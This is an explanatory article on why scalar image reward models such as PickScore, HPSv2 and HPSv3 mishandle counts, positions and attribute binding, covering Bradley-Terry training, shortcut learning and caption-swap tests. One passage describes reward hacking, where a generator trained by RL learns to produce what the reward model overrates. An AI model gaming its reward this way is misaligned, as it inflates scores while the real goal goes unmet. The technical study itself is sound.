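# Why scalar reward models for images miss relations between regions, counts and details of the prompt

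## How a scalar reward model scores an image, and the three judgements it is said to get wrong

A reward model is a neural network that estimates how much people would like the output of another AI system. An image reward model takes an image and the text it should match, and returns a number. Developers use these numbers to pick the best of several images and to train text-to-image generators, which draw a picture from a written prompt, and image editors, which change an existing picture according to an instruction. Reward models also score the answers of vision-language models (VLMs), language models that take images as input alongside text. The number stands in for human judgement because it would be too expensive to have people look at every image that a training run produces.

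A reward model can give a high score to a sharp, well-lit picture of three stop signs when the prompt specified four. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that widely used reward models are poor at counting, judging positions and matching attributes to objects. The cause is less clear, and the right fix depends on it.

### From an image and a prompt to one number

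The models at issue are scalar discriminative reward models. Such a model maps an image and a text to a single number, and its developers train it to rank the options people preferred above the ones they rejected. It has two parts. The backbone is a large pretrained network that turns the input into a vector, a long list of numbers, written h. The reward head is a small layer that turns the vector into a score. Su and colleagues use the simplest possible head, a linear one:

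r(x, c) = w · h(x, c) + b

Here x is the image, c is the text, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The head multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds everything up. Any information the backbone encodes about the image, such as the number of signs or the quality of the light, can affect the score only through this sum.

Scalar reward models use two main kinds of backbone. Older scorers such as PickScore and HPSv2 build on CLIP, which encodes the image and the text separately and then compares the two encodings. Newer ones such as HPSv3 build on a vision-language model (VLM), which passes the image and text through the same layers, where they can influence each other.

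The training data consist of preference pairs. Someone looks at two images made for the same prompt and marks the better one. Call the preferred image x⁺ and the rejected one x⁻. The standard way to learn from such pairs goes back to a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It treats the chance that a person prefers x⁺ as

P(x⁺ preferred to x⁻) = σ(r(x⁺, c) − r(x⁻, c)), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

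The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x⁺, c) − r(x⁻, c))

When the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.05 when the preferred image scores 3 points higher than the other and rises to 3.05 when it scores 3 points lower. Training adjusts the weights in the head, and usually in part of the backbone, to reduce the average loss.

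This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score does not change the loss. Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt does not change it either, because both images in a pair share the same prompt. Ordinary preference data therefore do not determine how an image's score under one caption should compare with its score under another, which will matter for testing.

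The formula also assumes that each image has a quality of its own, which does not depend on the images it is compared with. This assumption permits pointwise scoring, in which the model scores each image alone. Pointwise scores are convenient because a developer can set a threshold, filter a dataset or score a single image without needing a second one for reference. But Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Reward*, point out that their annotators can put candidates for the same prompt side by side when labelling, whereas a deployed pointwise model receives one image and one text at a time. A person who sees both stop-sign pictures may notice that one has an extra sign. The model has to count the signs correctly in each picture separately and turn each count into a score on a common scale.

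### Two uses of the score

The simpler use is best-of-n selection, which leaves the generator unchanged. The generator produces n candidates for a prompt, the reward model scores each of them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one.

In reinforcement learning (RL) the score trains the generator itself. The generator makes images, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the generator's weights toward images that score well. In outline, the algorithm maximises

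average reward − β × KL(tuned generator, original generator)

where the KL term measures how far the tuned generator's distribution of images has moved from the original's, and β sets the price of moving.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compares the compute needed for RL and best-of-16 selection with the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. RL needs a lot of compute once, for training, and nothing extra per image afterwards, while best-of-16 needs about sixteen times the usual compute for every prompt. Bhatnagar calculates that 1,000 GPU-hours of RL training equal the extra compute best-of-16 uses over about 134,000 prompts. Selection is also limited to images the generator has already drawn. For prompts that specify a position, such as one object left of another, a person who looked through eight images from the untuned model found a correct one for 52% of the prompts,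 while a single image from the RL-trained model was correct for 92%. The reward in that training run was an object detector with fixed rules, so these results show what RL can do with a score that checks positions.

When a reward model is used for selection, a scoring mistake gives the user the wrong one of n pictures. In RL, the generator can learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates. This is one form of reward hacking, in which the score rises because of flaws in the reward model while performance on the real goal stays the same or gets worse.

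### Scores and written verdicts

A generative reward model gives its judgement as text, which may be a critique, a rating from 1 to 5 or a choice of the better of two images. Developers usually train it like any language model, to predict the next word of example judgements.

*Joint Reward Modeling* (Yang, Long et al., 2026) describes a trade-off between discriminative and generative reward models. Discriminative models suit RL because they learn directly from human choices, run fast and give stable scores. Generative models are better at working out what an image shows and whether it follows an instruction, but writing out their reasoning is slow and takes a lot of compute. According to the paper, they are also harder to train on the available data, because people mostly supply comparisons and seldom the detailed explanations that a generative model would need to imitate.

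Whole-number ratings also lose resolution. A model that writes them can give two images a 4 even though one barely reaches 4 and the other falls just short of 5. A continuous score can separate them, which helps when ranking fifty candidates for the same prompt. A hybrid of the two approaches, which will come up again, is to ask a VLM a yes-or-no question about the image and use the probability of the word "Yes" as the score.

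### Three judgements

The claim that scalar models get three particular judgements wrong comes from the introduction to *Joint Reward Modeling* (February 2026). Yang and colleagues write that discriminative reward models often rely on "local visual patterns or shallow statistical cues" because they lack "reasoning supervision". As a result, they say, such models struggle with cross-region consistency, numerical relations and fine-grained text-image alignment. The passage motivates a new training method and does not measure the three failures. The experiments later in the paper report accuracy on image-editing benchmarks, without separate results for each failure. The claim is therefore better read as a hypothesis with a proposed cause, and the evidence for it has to come mostly from elsewhere. The three failures also need definitions, which the introduction does not give.

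Cross-region consistency means that separate parts of an image, or of a source image and its edited version, fit together as the text requires. One editing instruction in *Joint Reward Modeling* is to remove the woman outside a car and keep everything else intact. If an editor removes the woman but also changes the car from blue to grey, the car and the patch where she stood may each look perfect on their own. The error is visible only when the edited car is compared with the one in the source. An edit that left her reflection in the car window would also be inconsistent, but the conflict would be between two regions of the same image.

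Numerical relations include the number of objects in an image and how quantities in the image compare with those in the text. The clearest mismatch is an image with three stop signs for the prompt "A photo of four stop signs".

Fine-grained text-image alignment means that each object, attribute and relation named in the text is present in the image and attached to the right thing. For the prompt "a black mug with red liquid", a picture of a red mug with black liquid is wrong. A scorer that only checks whether each word is represented will miss the error, because the picture contains a mug, a liquid, something black and something red.

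These three kinds of mistake overlap. If a prompt asks for three people and two windows and the image shows two people and three windows, the counts are wrong, but the mistake could equally be described as a failure to attach each number to the right noun. It therefore seems best to check which kind of wrong image or wrong caption each experiment used.

Image generators still make many of these mistakes. *DynEval* (2026), an evaluation of text-to-image models, lists counting among the hardest abilities for models at every level of capability, and reports that performance falls quickly as prompts name more objects and attributes. Models also still struggle to attach attributes correctly, particularly when the prompt describes something unusual, such as unexpected relative sizes.

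### How polish crowds out the count

Yang and colleagues propose that the reward model learns a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label should measure. The Bradley-Terry loss can favour such a shortcut, as a small calculation shows.

In the example of the four stop signs, image A is polished but has three signs, while image B is plain but has four. Let the margin m be the score of the preferred image minus the score of the rejected one. The gradient of the loss, which determines how much a pair changes the model's weights, scales with 1 − σ(m). This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.05 at a margin of 3. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore adds almost nothing more to training, whatever the reason for the margin.

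In a hypothetical set of 1,000 training pairs, each pair has one polished and one plain image, and only one of the two shows the right count. The annotators are ideal and always prefer the image with the right count. In 953 pairs that image is also the polished one, because generators that are good at polish tend to be good at counting too. At the start of training every margin is 0, so each pair contributes 0.5 to the pull toward counting, for a total of 1,000 × 0.5 = 500.

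Suppose the model learns polish first, since polish is visible all over the picture and a count is not. A model that uses polish alone will settle on scoring the polished image 3 points higher, because σ(3) is 0.953, the share of labels that polish predicts. The 953 pairs in which the polished image won then pull toward counting with a strength of 0.047 each, or 45 in total. The 47 pairs in which the plain image won have a margin of −3 and pull with a strength of 0.953 each, which adds another 45. The total pull toward counting has dropped from 500 to 90. Because polish already explains most of the labels, little signal is left for learning to count. Image A still scores 3 points higher than image B, even though no annotator in this example cared about polish.

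Some training signal for counting remains, so with labels this clean and enough further training, a backbone that can count would learn the count. The example shows why learning is slow, but not that it is impossible. Half of the remaining signal, however, comes from 47 of the 1,000 pairs, and real labels are noisy. Su and colleagues cite agreement between annotators as low as 73% in preference data. Those 47 surprising labels look much the same whether somebody counted the signs or clicked on the wrong picture. Annotators also sometimes prefer the more attractive picture even though a sign is missing, and those labels train the model against counting.

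Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, found a second reason why small decisive differences get little weight. For a linear head, the size of the gradient is exactly

(1 − σ(m)) × ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

where the second factor is the distance between the backbone's vectors for the two options. Under a smoothness assumption, the same distance also caps the gradient for the backbone. If two options have nearly the same vector, the update is weak even when the model ranks them the wrong way round. Take a near-identical pair at distance 1 that the model misranks by 1 point: its pull on the head is 0.73 × 1 = 0.73. A very different pair at distance 10, which the model already ranks correctly by 1 point, pulls with 0.27 × 10 = 2.7. The pair that needs no correction has nearly four times the influence.

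Xie and colleagues checked this on language reward models. Among pairs with about the same margin, gradients still grew with the distance between the pair's vectors. Reasoning problems, where a single bug can separate a right answer from a wrong one, had the closest vectors and the weakest updates. When they rescaled each pair by the inverse of its distance, accuracy on the reasoning category of RewardBench, a standard test of language reward models, rose by more than 5%. They did not test images, but two photographs that differ by one stop sign seem analogous to two programs that differ by one bug, and the algebra applies to any backbone with a linear head.

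The obvious defence against the polish shortcut is to collect pairs of equally polished images that differ only in the count. But the two images' vectors in such a pair are likely to lie close together, so the loss would respond weakly to these pairs.

### One image, two captions

The usual measure of a reward model is preference accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the model gives the human choice the higher score. This measure cannot reveal the problem with the stop signs. In the imaginary data above, a scorer that measured only polish would reach 95% accuracy.

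In their shared-image test, Su and colleagues instead hold the image fixed and compare its scores under two captions, one correct and one incorrect. The model passes an item if r(x, correct caption) exceeds r(x, incorrect caption), and guessing gives 50%. Each score is the image's average score over all captions, plus or minus an amount specific to the caption. If polish adds 3 points to the average, it adds 3 points to both scores and cancels out of the comparison, leaving the model's response to the match between picture and text.

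They built the test out of existing benchmarks, turning each question into a correct caption and an altered or wrong one:

- Winoground tests word order. Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, wrote 400 items, each with two images and two captions that use the same words, such as "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" and its reverse.
- SugarCrepe tests small changes of wording. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, made 7,512 items in which the wrong caption adds, replaces or swaps an object or attribute, or replaces a relation.
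- WhatsUp, a small set from *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (2023), tests position, both within the frame ("top-left") and between objects ("above").
- CV-Bench, from *Cambrian-1* (2024), supplies a relation set, on whether one object is left or right of another or above or below it, and a count set.
- CountBench, from *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023), has 540 images, sixty for each number of objects from two to ten.

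A test that compares captions has to guard against wording that gives away the answer without the image. Hsieh and colleagues had two language models choose between captions in earlier benchmarks without receiving the image. One model rated how plausible a sentence is, and the other rated its grammar. On nine of ten tasks these blind models did better than the best of 17 versions of CLIP, because so many wrong captions were absurd or ungrammatical ("olives and grapes inside a plate"). For SugarCrepe, they had ChatGPT write fluent alternatives, removed by hand those that happened to be true of the image, and then discarded items until neither blind model had an advantage. The CV-Bench relation questions also seem free of such clues. In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026), two open VLMs answered 49.7% of them correctly without the image, against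 50% for guessing. The same check can't be used to test the count questions, because a blank image led the models to answer "0".

The loss used in ordinary preference training does not constrain any part of the score that depends only on the prompt. A reward model could in principle rank images perfectly under every prompt and still score one caption above another regardless of the image. It would then fail test items that pair one image with two captions, for a reason that does no harm in best-of-n selection, where the prompt never changes. Winoground offers some protection because each of its captions is right for one image and wrong for the other, so a fixed bias towards one caption makes the model get one comparison right and the other wrong. Thrush and colleagues' measure gives credit only when the model gets both right, so random guessing earns 25%. For the other parts of the test,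 a low score is good evidence of a problem, but it is best read alongside results on images that the reward model helped to select or that came from a generator it helped to train.

The test also barely covers one of the three judgements, cross-region consistency in editing. Its items concern counts, positions, objects and attributes, and none presents a source image with its edit, so this judgement needs a different kind of evidence.

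### Four candidate causes

If a reward model scores the three-sign picture above the four-sign one, the fault could lie in the encoder, the preference data, the training objective or the readout.

The error comes from the encoder if the pretrained backbone gives the black mug with red liquid and the red mug with black liquid nearly the same vector, because the head then has no basis for scoring them differently. Testing the backbone before any preference training can check this. A failure at that stage is evidence that the encoder is the source, while a success largely rules it out and means the error arose later. However, the backbone has no reward head at that stage, so Su and colleagues score it by the probability of "Yes". A drop between that score and the finished reward model's score therefore combines the effect of training with the effect of a new readout.

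The training data are the cause if the preferred image in a pair seldom depends on the count, or if annotators overlooked the count. An experiment can test this by changing only the pairs and keeping the same backbone, loss and head. If the model learns to count once the training set includes pairs in which polish does not reveal the preferred image, it already had the capacity to count. A stricter test also keeps the number of pairs constant, since more data of any kind might help.

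To test the effect of the objective, researchers can change the loss while keeping the same image pairs and network. The rescaling by Xie and colleagues is an experiment of this type. Another would be to use a version of the loss that Jin and colleagues prefer, which trains the model to match the size of the gap between two human ratings. The Bradley-Terry loss only trains the model to put the two images in the right order, and it can keep widening a gap between their scores that should stay small. Yang and colleagues add a second loss on written explanations, but the effect of this change is harder to interpret because the explanations are new data as well as a new objective.

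The remaining possible cause is the readout, the step that turns the vector h into a score. The vector may contain the count in a form that a single weighted sum cannot extract. One can test this by freezing the trained backbone and training a new classifier to predict the number of signs from its vectors. If even a flexible classifier fails, the count is either missing from the vectors or impractical to recover, and a better head will not help. If a linear classifier succeeds, a linear head could have used the count too, so the problem lies in the data or the objective that set the head's weights. The evidence against the linear readout is strongest when only a more complex method can recover the count from the same vectors. A generative judge that counts correctly does not quite show that the linear readout is at fault, because the judge also performs many more steps of computation as it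 writes.

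## CLIP-based scorers tested on word order and position

ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2, three widely used reward models from 2023, all start from encoders pretrained to match images with captions. CLIP, the best known of these encoders, scores close to chance on tests of word order and position before any preference training, so an explanation of the reward models' errors has to start with the encoder.

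### One vector per picture, one per caption

CLIP, which Radford and colleagues published in 2021, consists of two separate networks. One turns a picture into a single vector i, and the other turns a caption into a single vector t of the same length. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

s(i, t) = (i · t) / (‖i‖ ‖t‖)

Training takes a batch of N pictures, each with its own caption, and computes the similarity of every picture to every caption in the batch. For picture k the loss is

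loss = −log [ exp(s_kk / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_kj / τ) ]

where s_kj is the similarity of picture k to caption j, and τ is a small constant that stretches the differences. A matching term does the same for each caption across the pictures. The loss falls as a picture's own caption pulls ahead of the other N − 1, which are simply the captions of whatever other pictures landed in the batch.

The wrong captions in a training batch are nearly always easy to reject. For a photo of a black mug with red liquid, they might describe dogs and beaches, so recognising the mug is enough. If a batch has 1,000 captions and the correct one scores 10 higher than each of the others after division by τ, the loss is about 0.04. If one of the wrong captions were "a red mug with black liquid", and the model scored it level with the correct one, the loss would rise to 0.72. But random batches hardly ever contain such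 a caption, so failing to tell the two apart barely raises the average loss. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) explain CLIP's trouble with attributes this way, arguing that the training objective does not depend on which attribute goes with which object.

### Adding human preferences

PickScore and HPSv2 keep CLIP's two encoders and its similarity score. Training on human preferences adjusts the encoders so that the preferred image scores as more similar to the prompt. ImageReward builds on BLIP, a related model whose text encoder can also attend to parts of the image while it processes the caption. ImageReward adds a small head that turns the result into a score.

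Each scorer has its own dataset of human choices between images for the same prompt. ImageReward has ImageRewardDB, with about 130,000 pairs. PickScore has Pick-a-Pic, an open dataset of choices by users of image generators, and HPSv2 has HPDv2. Ba, Zhang and colleagues objected in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) that all three datasets consist mostly of images of much lower quality than current generators produce. They built a replacement using 360,000 prompts from the second version of Pick-a-Pic.

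### The two mugs

Working out which features belong to the same object is known as the binding problem. Suppose the text encoder did nothing more than add up one vector per word. Leaving out the small words, it would give

t("a black mug with red liquid") = u_black + u_mug + u_red + u_liquid

and "a red mug with black liquid" would have exactly the same sum. Every picture would then get the same score under both captions. Researchers call this a bag-of-words model, because it keeps the words and throws away their arrangement.

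CLIP's vectors for whole scenes are fairly close to sums of vectors for the individual concepts in them. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) tested this on synthetic scenes with two objects. It estimated a vector for each colour, shape and so on by averaging over all the scenes that contained it, then checked how well sums of these vectors reproduced CLIP's vectors for whole scenes. The sums explained up to 84% of the variance for text and 71% for images when a concept's vector could depend on which of the two places in the scene its object occupied. With one vector per concept regardless of place, the image figure fell to 30%, while the text figure barely changed. The drop for images suggests that CLIP's image vectors encode where objects are.

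Sums of vectors for whole objects ("red cube" as one unit) did better still, at 92% for text and 84% for images. So a CLIP vector is mostly a list of concepts, plus a smaller part that depends on how they combine. Write the two mug captions as t₁ = c + b₁ and t₂ = c + b₂, where c is the shared list and the b's are the parts specific to each combination. If the two vectors have the same length, the difference between their scores for an image i is proportional to

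i · (b₁ − b₂)

and the shared list has cancelled out. CLIP can tell the captions apart only if the small binding part of the text vector lines up with something in the image vector.

Two papers from 2022 gave early evidence that CLIP's scores usually don't reflect how the words in a caption are arranged. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, compared an image's similarity to its own caption with its similarity to a rearranged version. When Koishigarina and colleagues ran CLIP on that benchmark, it chose correctly 63% of the time for both attributes and relations. *Winoground*, by Thrush and colleagues, also used reordered captions and supported the same conclusion. Because real photographs can contain clues unrelated to binding, such as an unusual colour for an object, Koishigarina and colleagues also tested CLIP on rendered scenes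 with two objects and swapped their attributes. CLIP scored between 50% and 56% on three sets of these scenes, close to guessing.

### Missing from the vectors, or lost in the comparison

A score near 50% could mean that the encoders never captured which colour went with which shape, or that each captured it differently and the cosine similarity between their embeddings failed to reflect the match.

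To separate these possibilities, Koishigarina and colleagues froze CLIP and trained linear classifiers on either image vectors or caption vectors alone. Each classifier predicted the colour of one shape, such as the cube. The test used combinations of colour and shape absent from training. On CLEVR, a set of rendered geometric shapes in eight colours, the classifiers were right 96% of the time from images and 100% from captions, compared with 12% for guessing.

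But guessing, at 12%, is too weak a baseline. The same team trained control encoders to recognise every attribute present without tying any of them to an object, and classifiers on those encoders' vectors still reached 66% for images and 85% for text. CLIP beats these controls, but by a much smaller margin than it beats guessing.

Their repair is more persuasive. They inserted a single matrix A into the comparison, so that the score became i · (A t), and trained only that matrix, using captions with swapped attributes as the wrong answers. Accuracy on choosing between the true and swapped captions rose from 58% to 95% on CLEVR's held-out scenes, and from about 50% to 94% or more on the other two sets. Both encoders stayed frozen, so their vectors must already have contained the information needed to tell the captions apart. This largely rules out the encoders as the cause of the failure,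 at least for simple scenes. The gain was smaller on photographs, where accuracy on SugarCrepe's swapped captions rose from 62% to 74%, about the same as the 75% other researchers reached by fine-tuning the whole of CLIP on rearranged captions. The experiment changes the readout and the training data together, so it doesn't show which contributed more to the improvement.

Crowded scenes are harder. Koishigarina and colleagues found that the accuracy of their image classifiers fell from around 90% with two objects to around 60% with many. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used pictures with 18 coloured shapes each to measure how much an encoder's output reduces the uncertainty about which combinations of colour and shape are present. The total uncertainty was 39.9 bits. In DINOv2, an image encoder that learns without captions, the single summary vector removed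 19.4 bits (48.5%), while the separate vectors for each patch of the image together removed 36.8 bits (92.2%). The network therefore contains most of the binding information but loses about half of it when it condenses the picture into one vector.

The binding information that survives is also hard to extract. A linear classifier on DINOv2's summary vector recovered only 14.3% of it, and less than 1% of what remained to be learned once the colours and shapes present were known. A more flexible classifier recovered the 48.5%. This gap would count against a linear readout, although none of these scorers uses DINOv2 as its backbone. For CLIP, Huang and colleagues tested the summary vector joined to an average of the patch vectors. This combined vector held between 40% and 69% of the binding information beyond the features themselves, depending on the dataset.

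Researchers disagree about whether a system with one vector per input could ever do better. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) claim to prove that no CLIP-like space can represent basic image content and also represent attribute binding, spatial relations or negation. Their argument begins with the lemma that the vector for a picture of two objects must be the sum of the vectors for each object alone. To derive it, they assume that the picture's vector has the highest possible similarity to its own objects and the lowest possible similarity to everything else.

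That assumption seems stronger than necessary. The paper's own condition for representing content requires only that a picture score higher with captions that name its objects than with captions that name others. Let c be the unit vector along the sum of two object vectors, and b a unit vector at right angles to all the object vectors. One arrangement of attributes could get the vector c + 0.3b and the swapped arrangement c − 0.3b. Both would still be closer to the right objects than to any others, but the cosine between them would be 0.83, far enough below 1 to tell them apart.

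Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of encoders from scratch, with CLIP's type of loss, on synthetic scenes that covered a controlled share of all possible objects, then tested them on objects left out of training. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy at telling correct from swapped combinations went from below chance to nearly perfect as coverage rose from 30% to 40%. In most of these experiments both encoders received lists of symbols rather than pictures, so the result shows that a single vector can hold the information needed to tell the combinations apart, but is weaker evidence of how easily encoders would learn this from photographs.

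The same paper suggests that CLIP itself falls short because it combines concepts irregularly. It reports training small networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of the scene's contents. For unseen combinations, the predicted image vectors usually revealed the separate colours and shapes, but identified the whole object less than 20% of the time. If each encoder more or less memorises its combinations, the image and text encoders have no common rule to keep them in agreement on a new one.

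To avoid relying on a single vector, Kang and colleagues propose keeping the similarity between every word of the caption and every patch of the image, and using a small network to turn that grid into a score. They report gains over CLIP-like models across several benchmarks. Huang and colleagues' patch results are an independent reason to expect this to help, whether or not the proof holds.

### The scorers on the shared-image test

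Su and colleagues ran CLIP and the three preference scorers on their shared-image test. The last row of the table instead gives ordinary preference accuracy on held-out pairs from ImageRewardDB. All figures are percentages, and random guessing would score 50%.

| Test | CLIP | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground (same words, rearranged) | 55.4 | 56.8 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
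| CV-Bench relations (left/right, above/below) | 53.5 | 51.8 | 51.7 | 48.9 |
| WhatsUp (position) | 48.9 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 50.0 |
| SugarCrepe, something added | 89.9 | 96.1 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| SugarCrepe, something replaced | 85.4 | 88.4 | 80.6 | 81.9 |
| SugarCrepe, two things swapped | 71.9 | 83.9 | 64.9 | 67.0 |
| Preference accuracy | 57.1 | 65.1 | 61.6 | 65.7 |

With preference training, HPSv2 agrees with human choices nearly 9 points more often than CLIP does, but no scorer beats CLIP by more than about 3 points on the three tests in the top rows. Winoground allows at most 800 comparisons, so luck alone would move a result by a couple of points either way. The scorers are probably a little better than chance on Winoground, but they are not reliably better than chance on position.

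Comparing results on added objects and swapped captions shows that the models rely on words with no counterpart in the image. When the wrong caption mentions something that isn't in the image, ImageReward detects the error 96% of the time. A bag-of-words scorer can do this, because one word in the caption matches nothing in the image. Every model does worse on swapped captions, which contain no such word.

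ImageReward's 84% on swaps is still far too high for a model that ignores word order. Its text encoder can attend to the image, which may help it match attributes to objects. Odd wording is unlikely to explain the whole result, because Hsieh and colleagues filtered SugarCrepe to remove captions that could be identified as wrong without the image. But ImageReward scores only 52% on WhatsUp.

Position seems to be a separate difficulty from word order. The captions "a mug above a plate" and "a mug below a plate" contain different words, so even a bag-of-words encoder gives them different vectors. But a picture with a mug above a plate also has a plate below a mug, so both "above" and "below" apply to it, and detecting that a word applies doesn't identify the correct caption. WhatsUp also includes simple placements such as "top-left", which don't have this ambiguity, but including them doesn't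 improve the scorers' overall results. The variance figures above suggest that image vectors may encode where objects are, but nobody trained the caption vectors to match that information.

A strong fixed bias toward one caption would alone pull a Winoground result toward 50%. An experiment by Ba and colleagues avoids this problem because it only compares images made for the same prompt. They trained the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo on each of the scorers and then ran GenEval, a benchmark that checks generated images for objects, counts, colours and positions. The generator got positions right 25% of the time before training, 28% after training on ImageReward, 27% after HPSv2 and 24% after PickScore. If a scorer judged position well enough to be useful, training on it should have raised accuracy more.

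### Images richer than their prompt

Ba and colleagues have the opposite complaint. In their view, scorers based on CLIP and BLIP mark an image down for showing more than the prompt mentions. They split the information in an image v into a part shared with the text t, written I(v; t), and a part the text does not cover, I(v|t), and argue that CLIP's score behaves roughly like

I(v; t) / √( I(t) × (I(v; t) + I(v|t)) )

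If a prompt has 4 units of information, a plain image that captures 3 of them and adds 1 of its own scores 3 / √(4 × 4) = 0.75. A detailed image that captures all 4 and adds 12 of its own scores 4 / √(4 × 16) = 0.5, although it follows the prompt better. The formula is an analogy, since CLIP computes a cosine between learned vectors and doesn't measure information, but it is plausible that extra detail in an image lowers its CLIP score too.

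The measured effect is smaller than the complaint implies. Ba and colleagues had a language model expand simple prompts into detailed ones, generated images from both, and scored all the images against the simple prompt. The average CLIP score fell from 0.340 to 0.326 and the average ImageReward score from 0.955 to 0.914. HPSv2 and PickScore barely changed, going from 0.277 to 0.276 and from 22.03 to 22.01. Some of the drop may be justified, because a generator given a long prompt can omit part of the short one.

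Each item in Pick-High, the dataset from Ba and colleagues, has a rejected and a preferred image from Pick-a-Pic, plus a third, richer image that a recent generator made from an expanded prompt. CLIP scored the third image above the preferred one in 53% of cases. The preference scorers did so more often, ImageReward in 58% of cases, HPSv2 in 72% and PickScore in 75%, but still less often than Ba and colleagues wanted.

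The proposed remedy is the image-contained-text (ICT) score, which asks how much of the prompt is in the image and ignores whatever else the image contains. Training labels for ordinary images come from CLIP, with a ceiling:

label = min( CLIP(image, prompt) / θ, 1 )

If the threshold θ is 0.30, for example, a similarity of 0.27 gives a label of 0.9, and any similarity of 0.30 or more gives a label of 1. Images from expanded prompts automatically get a label of 1 for both the simple and the expanded prompt. Ba and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to reproduce these labels, then trained another model, HP (high preference), to rank images by quality without any text. The combined ICT-HP score is the product of the two models' scores.

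ICT-HP averages 88.8% on the three-way rankings and PickScore averages 79.0%, so the paper claims an improvement of about 10 points. All of that gain comes from comparisons with the third image, where ICT-HP is right 100% of the time. Ba and colleagues ranked that image top by design, and it came from a newer generator than the other two, so a model could get a perfect score on these comparisons by recognising the generator's style. On the pairs where a person chose between the images, ICT-HP gets 66.4% and PickScore 74.8%.

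A study with ten annotators and 300 prompts gives better support for the method and suggests that it produces pictures people like. The annotators preferred images from a generator trained on ICT-HP to those from the untrained generator 67% of the time, and to those from a generator trained on PickScore 71% of the time.

ICT and HP do little to distinguish a black mug with red liquid from a red mug with black liquid. The ICT labels for ordinary images come from CLIP similarity, so the two mugs get the same label if CLIP scores them as equally similar to the prompt. HP does not take the prompt as input. Training the generator on ICT raised accuracy on GenEval's test of matching colours to objects only from 55% to 56%, though accuracy on position rose from 25% to 31%.

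### Whether one similarity score explains both

Both complaints follow from the bag-of-words view. If vectors are sums of concepts, swapping two attributes changes neither the sum nor the score. Adding things the caption doesn't mention turns the image's vector away from the caption's. For example, if the concept vectors are orthogonal and equal in length, an image of only a mug and a plate has a cosine of 1 with the caption "a mug and a plate". Adding a tablecloth and a window to the image lowers the cosine to 0.71, even though everything in the caption is still there.

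But the cosine is probably not the root cause of these failures. ImageReward doesn't compare two finished vectors, and it is no better than the others on position. The repairs also suggest this. Koishigarina and colleagues' matrix and the ICT score both still end in a product of one image vector and one text vector, and they mainly change the examples and targets used in training.

Training on human preferences reduces only one of the two failures. PickScore and HPSv2, which start from CLIP-type encoders, rank the richer image first about 20 points more often than CLIP does, but they still perform at chance level on left versus right and above versus below. This is probably because people's choices between images carry much more information about detail and finish than about whether the mug is on the correct side of the plate.

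## HPSv3: what preference training removed from a capable vision-language model

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaced CLIP with a stronger encoder, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, and trained it on more than ten times as many preference pairs as ImageRewardDB contains. The resulting scorer, also called HPSv3, distinguishes left from right far more reliably than the CLIP-based scorers do. But on the shared-image test it does worse than a similar model with no preference training.

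### How HPSv3 works

HPSv3 is built on Qwen2-VL-7B, an open vision-language model. A small network of several layers computes the reward from the model's output, which is more flexible than using a single weighted sum. Ma and colleagues trained every part of the model, including the image encoder.

Annotators often disagree, and some labels are mistakes. To limit the damage, HPSv3 predicts two numbers for each image: a mean score μ and a spread s. It treats the score r as a draw from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with that mean and standard deviation. The chance that a person prefers image 1 is then an average over all the scores the two images might have:

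P(x₁ preferred to x₂) = E[ σ(r₁ − r₂) ], with r₁ ~ N(μ₁, s₁²) and r₂ ~ N(μ₂, s₂²)

Here σ is the sigmoid and E is the average. The loss is still −log P for the image people preferred. After training, μ alone is the score.

Suppose annotators prefer an image whose mean score is 3 points below the other's. With no spread, P is 0.05 and the loss is 3.05. If both images have a spread of 2, P rises to 0.18, the loss falls to about 1.7, and the gradient on the difference between the means drops from 0.95 to 0.43. But the spread also raises the loss on pairs that the model ranks correctly (from 0.05 to 0.20 at a lead of 3 points), so a wide spread lowers the total loss only for images whose labels often contradict the model's ranking. This reduces the harm from a careless click, but it could also weaken a correct label that looks like a mistake, such as when an annotator chooses the plain picture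 because it has all four stop signs.

The Gaussian changes little. With the same backbone, Ma and colleagues got 76.3% preference accuracy on their own test set using the ordinary loss and 76.9% using the Gaussian. The largest gain on any of their four test sets was 2.2 points. The backbone mattered much more. On their own test set, CLIP reached 63.5% and a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL reached 66.3%.

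The training set has about 1.52 million pairs. Roughly 650,000 come from a new dataset, HPDv3, which adds images from recent generators and high-quality photographs to the older material. The rest come from HPDv2 (250,000), Pick-a-Pic (350,000), ImageRewardDB (120,000) and choices made by users of the image generator Midjourney (150,000).

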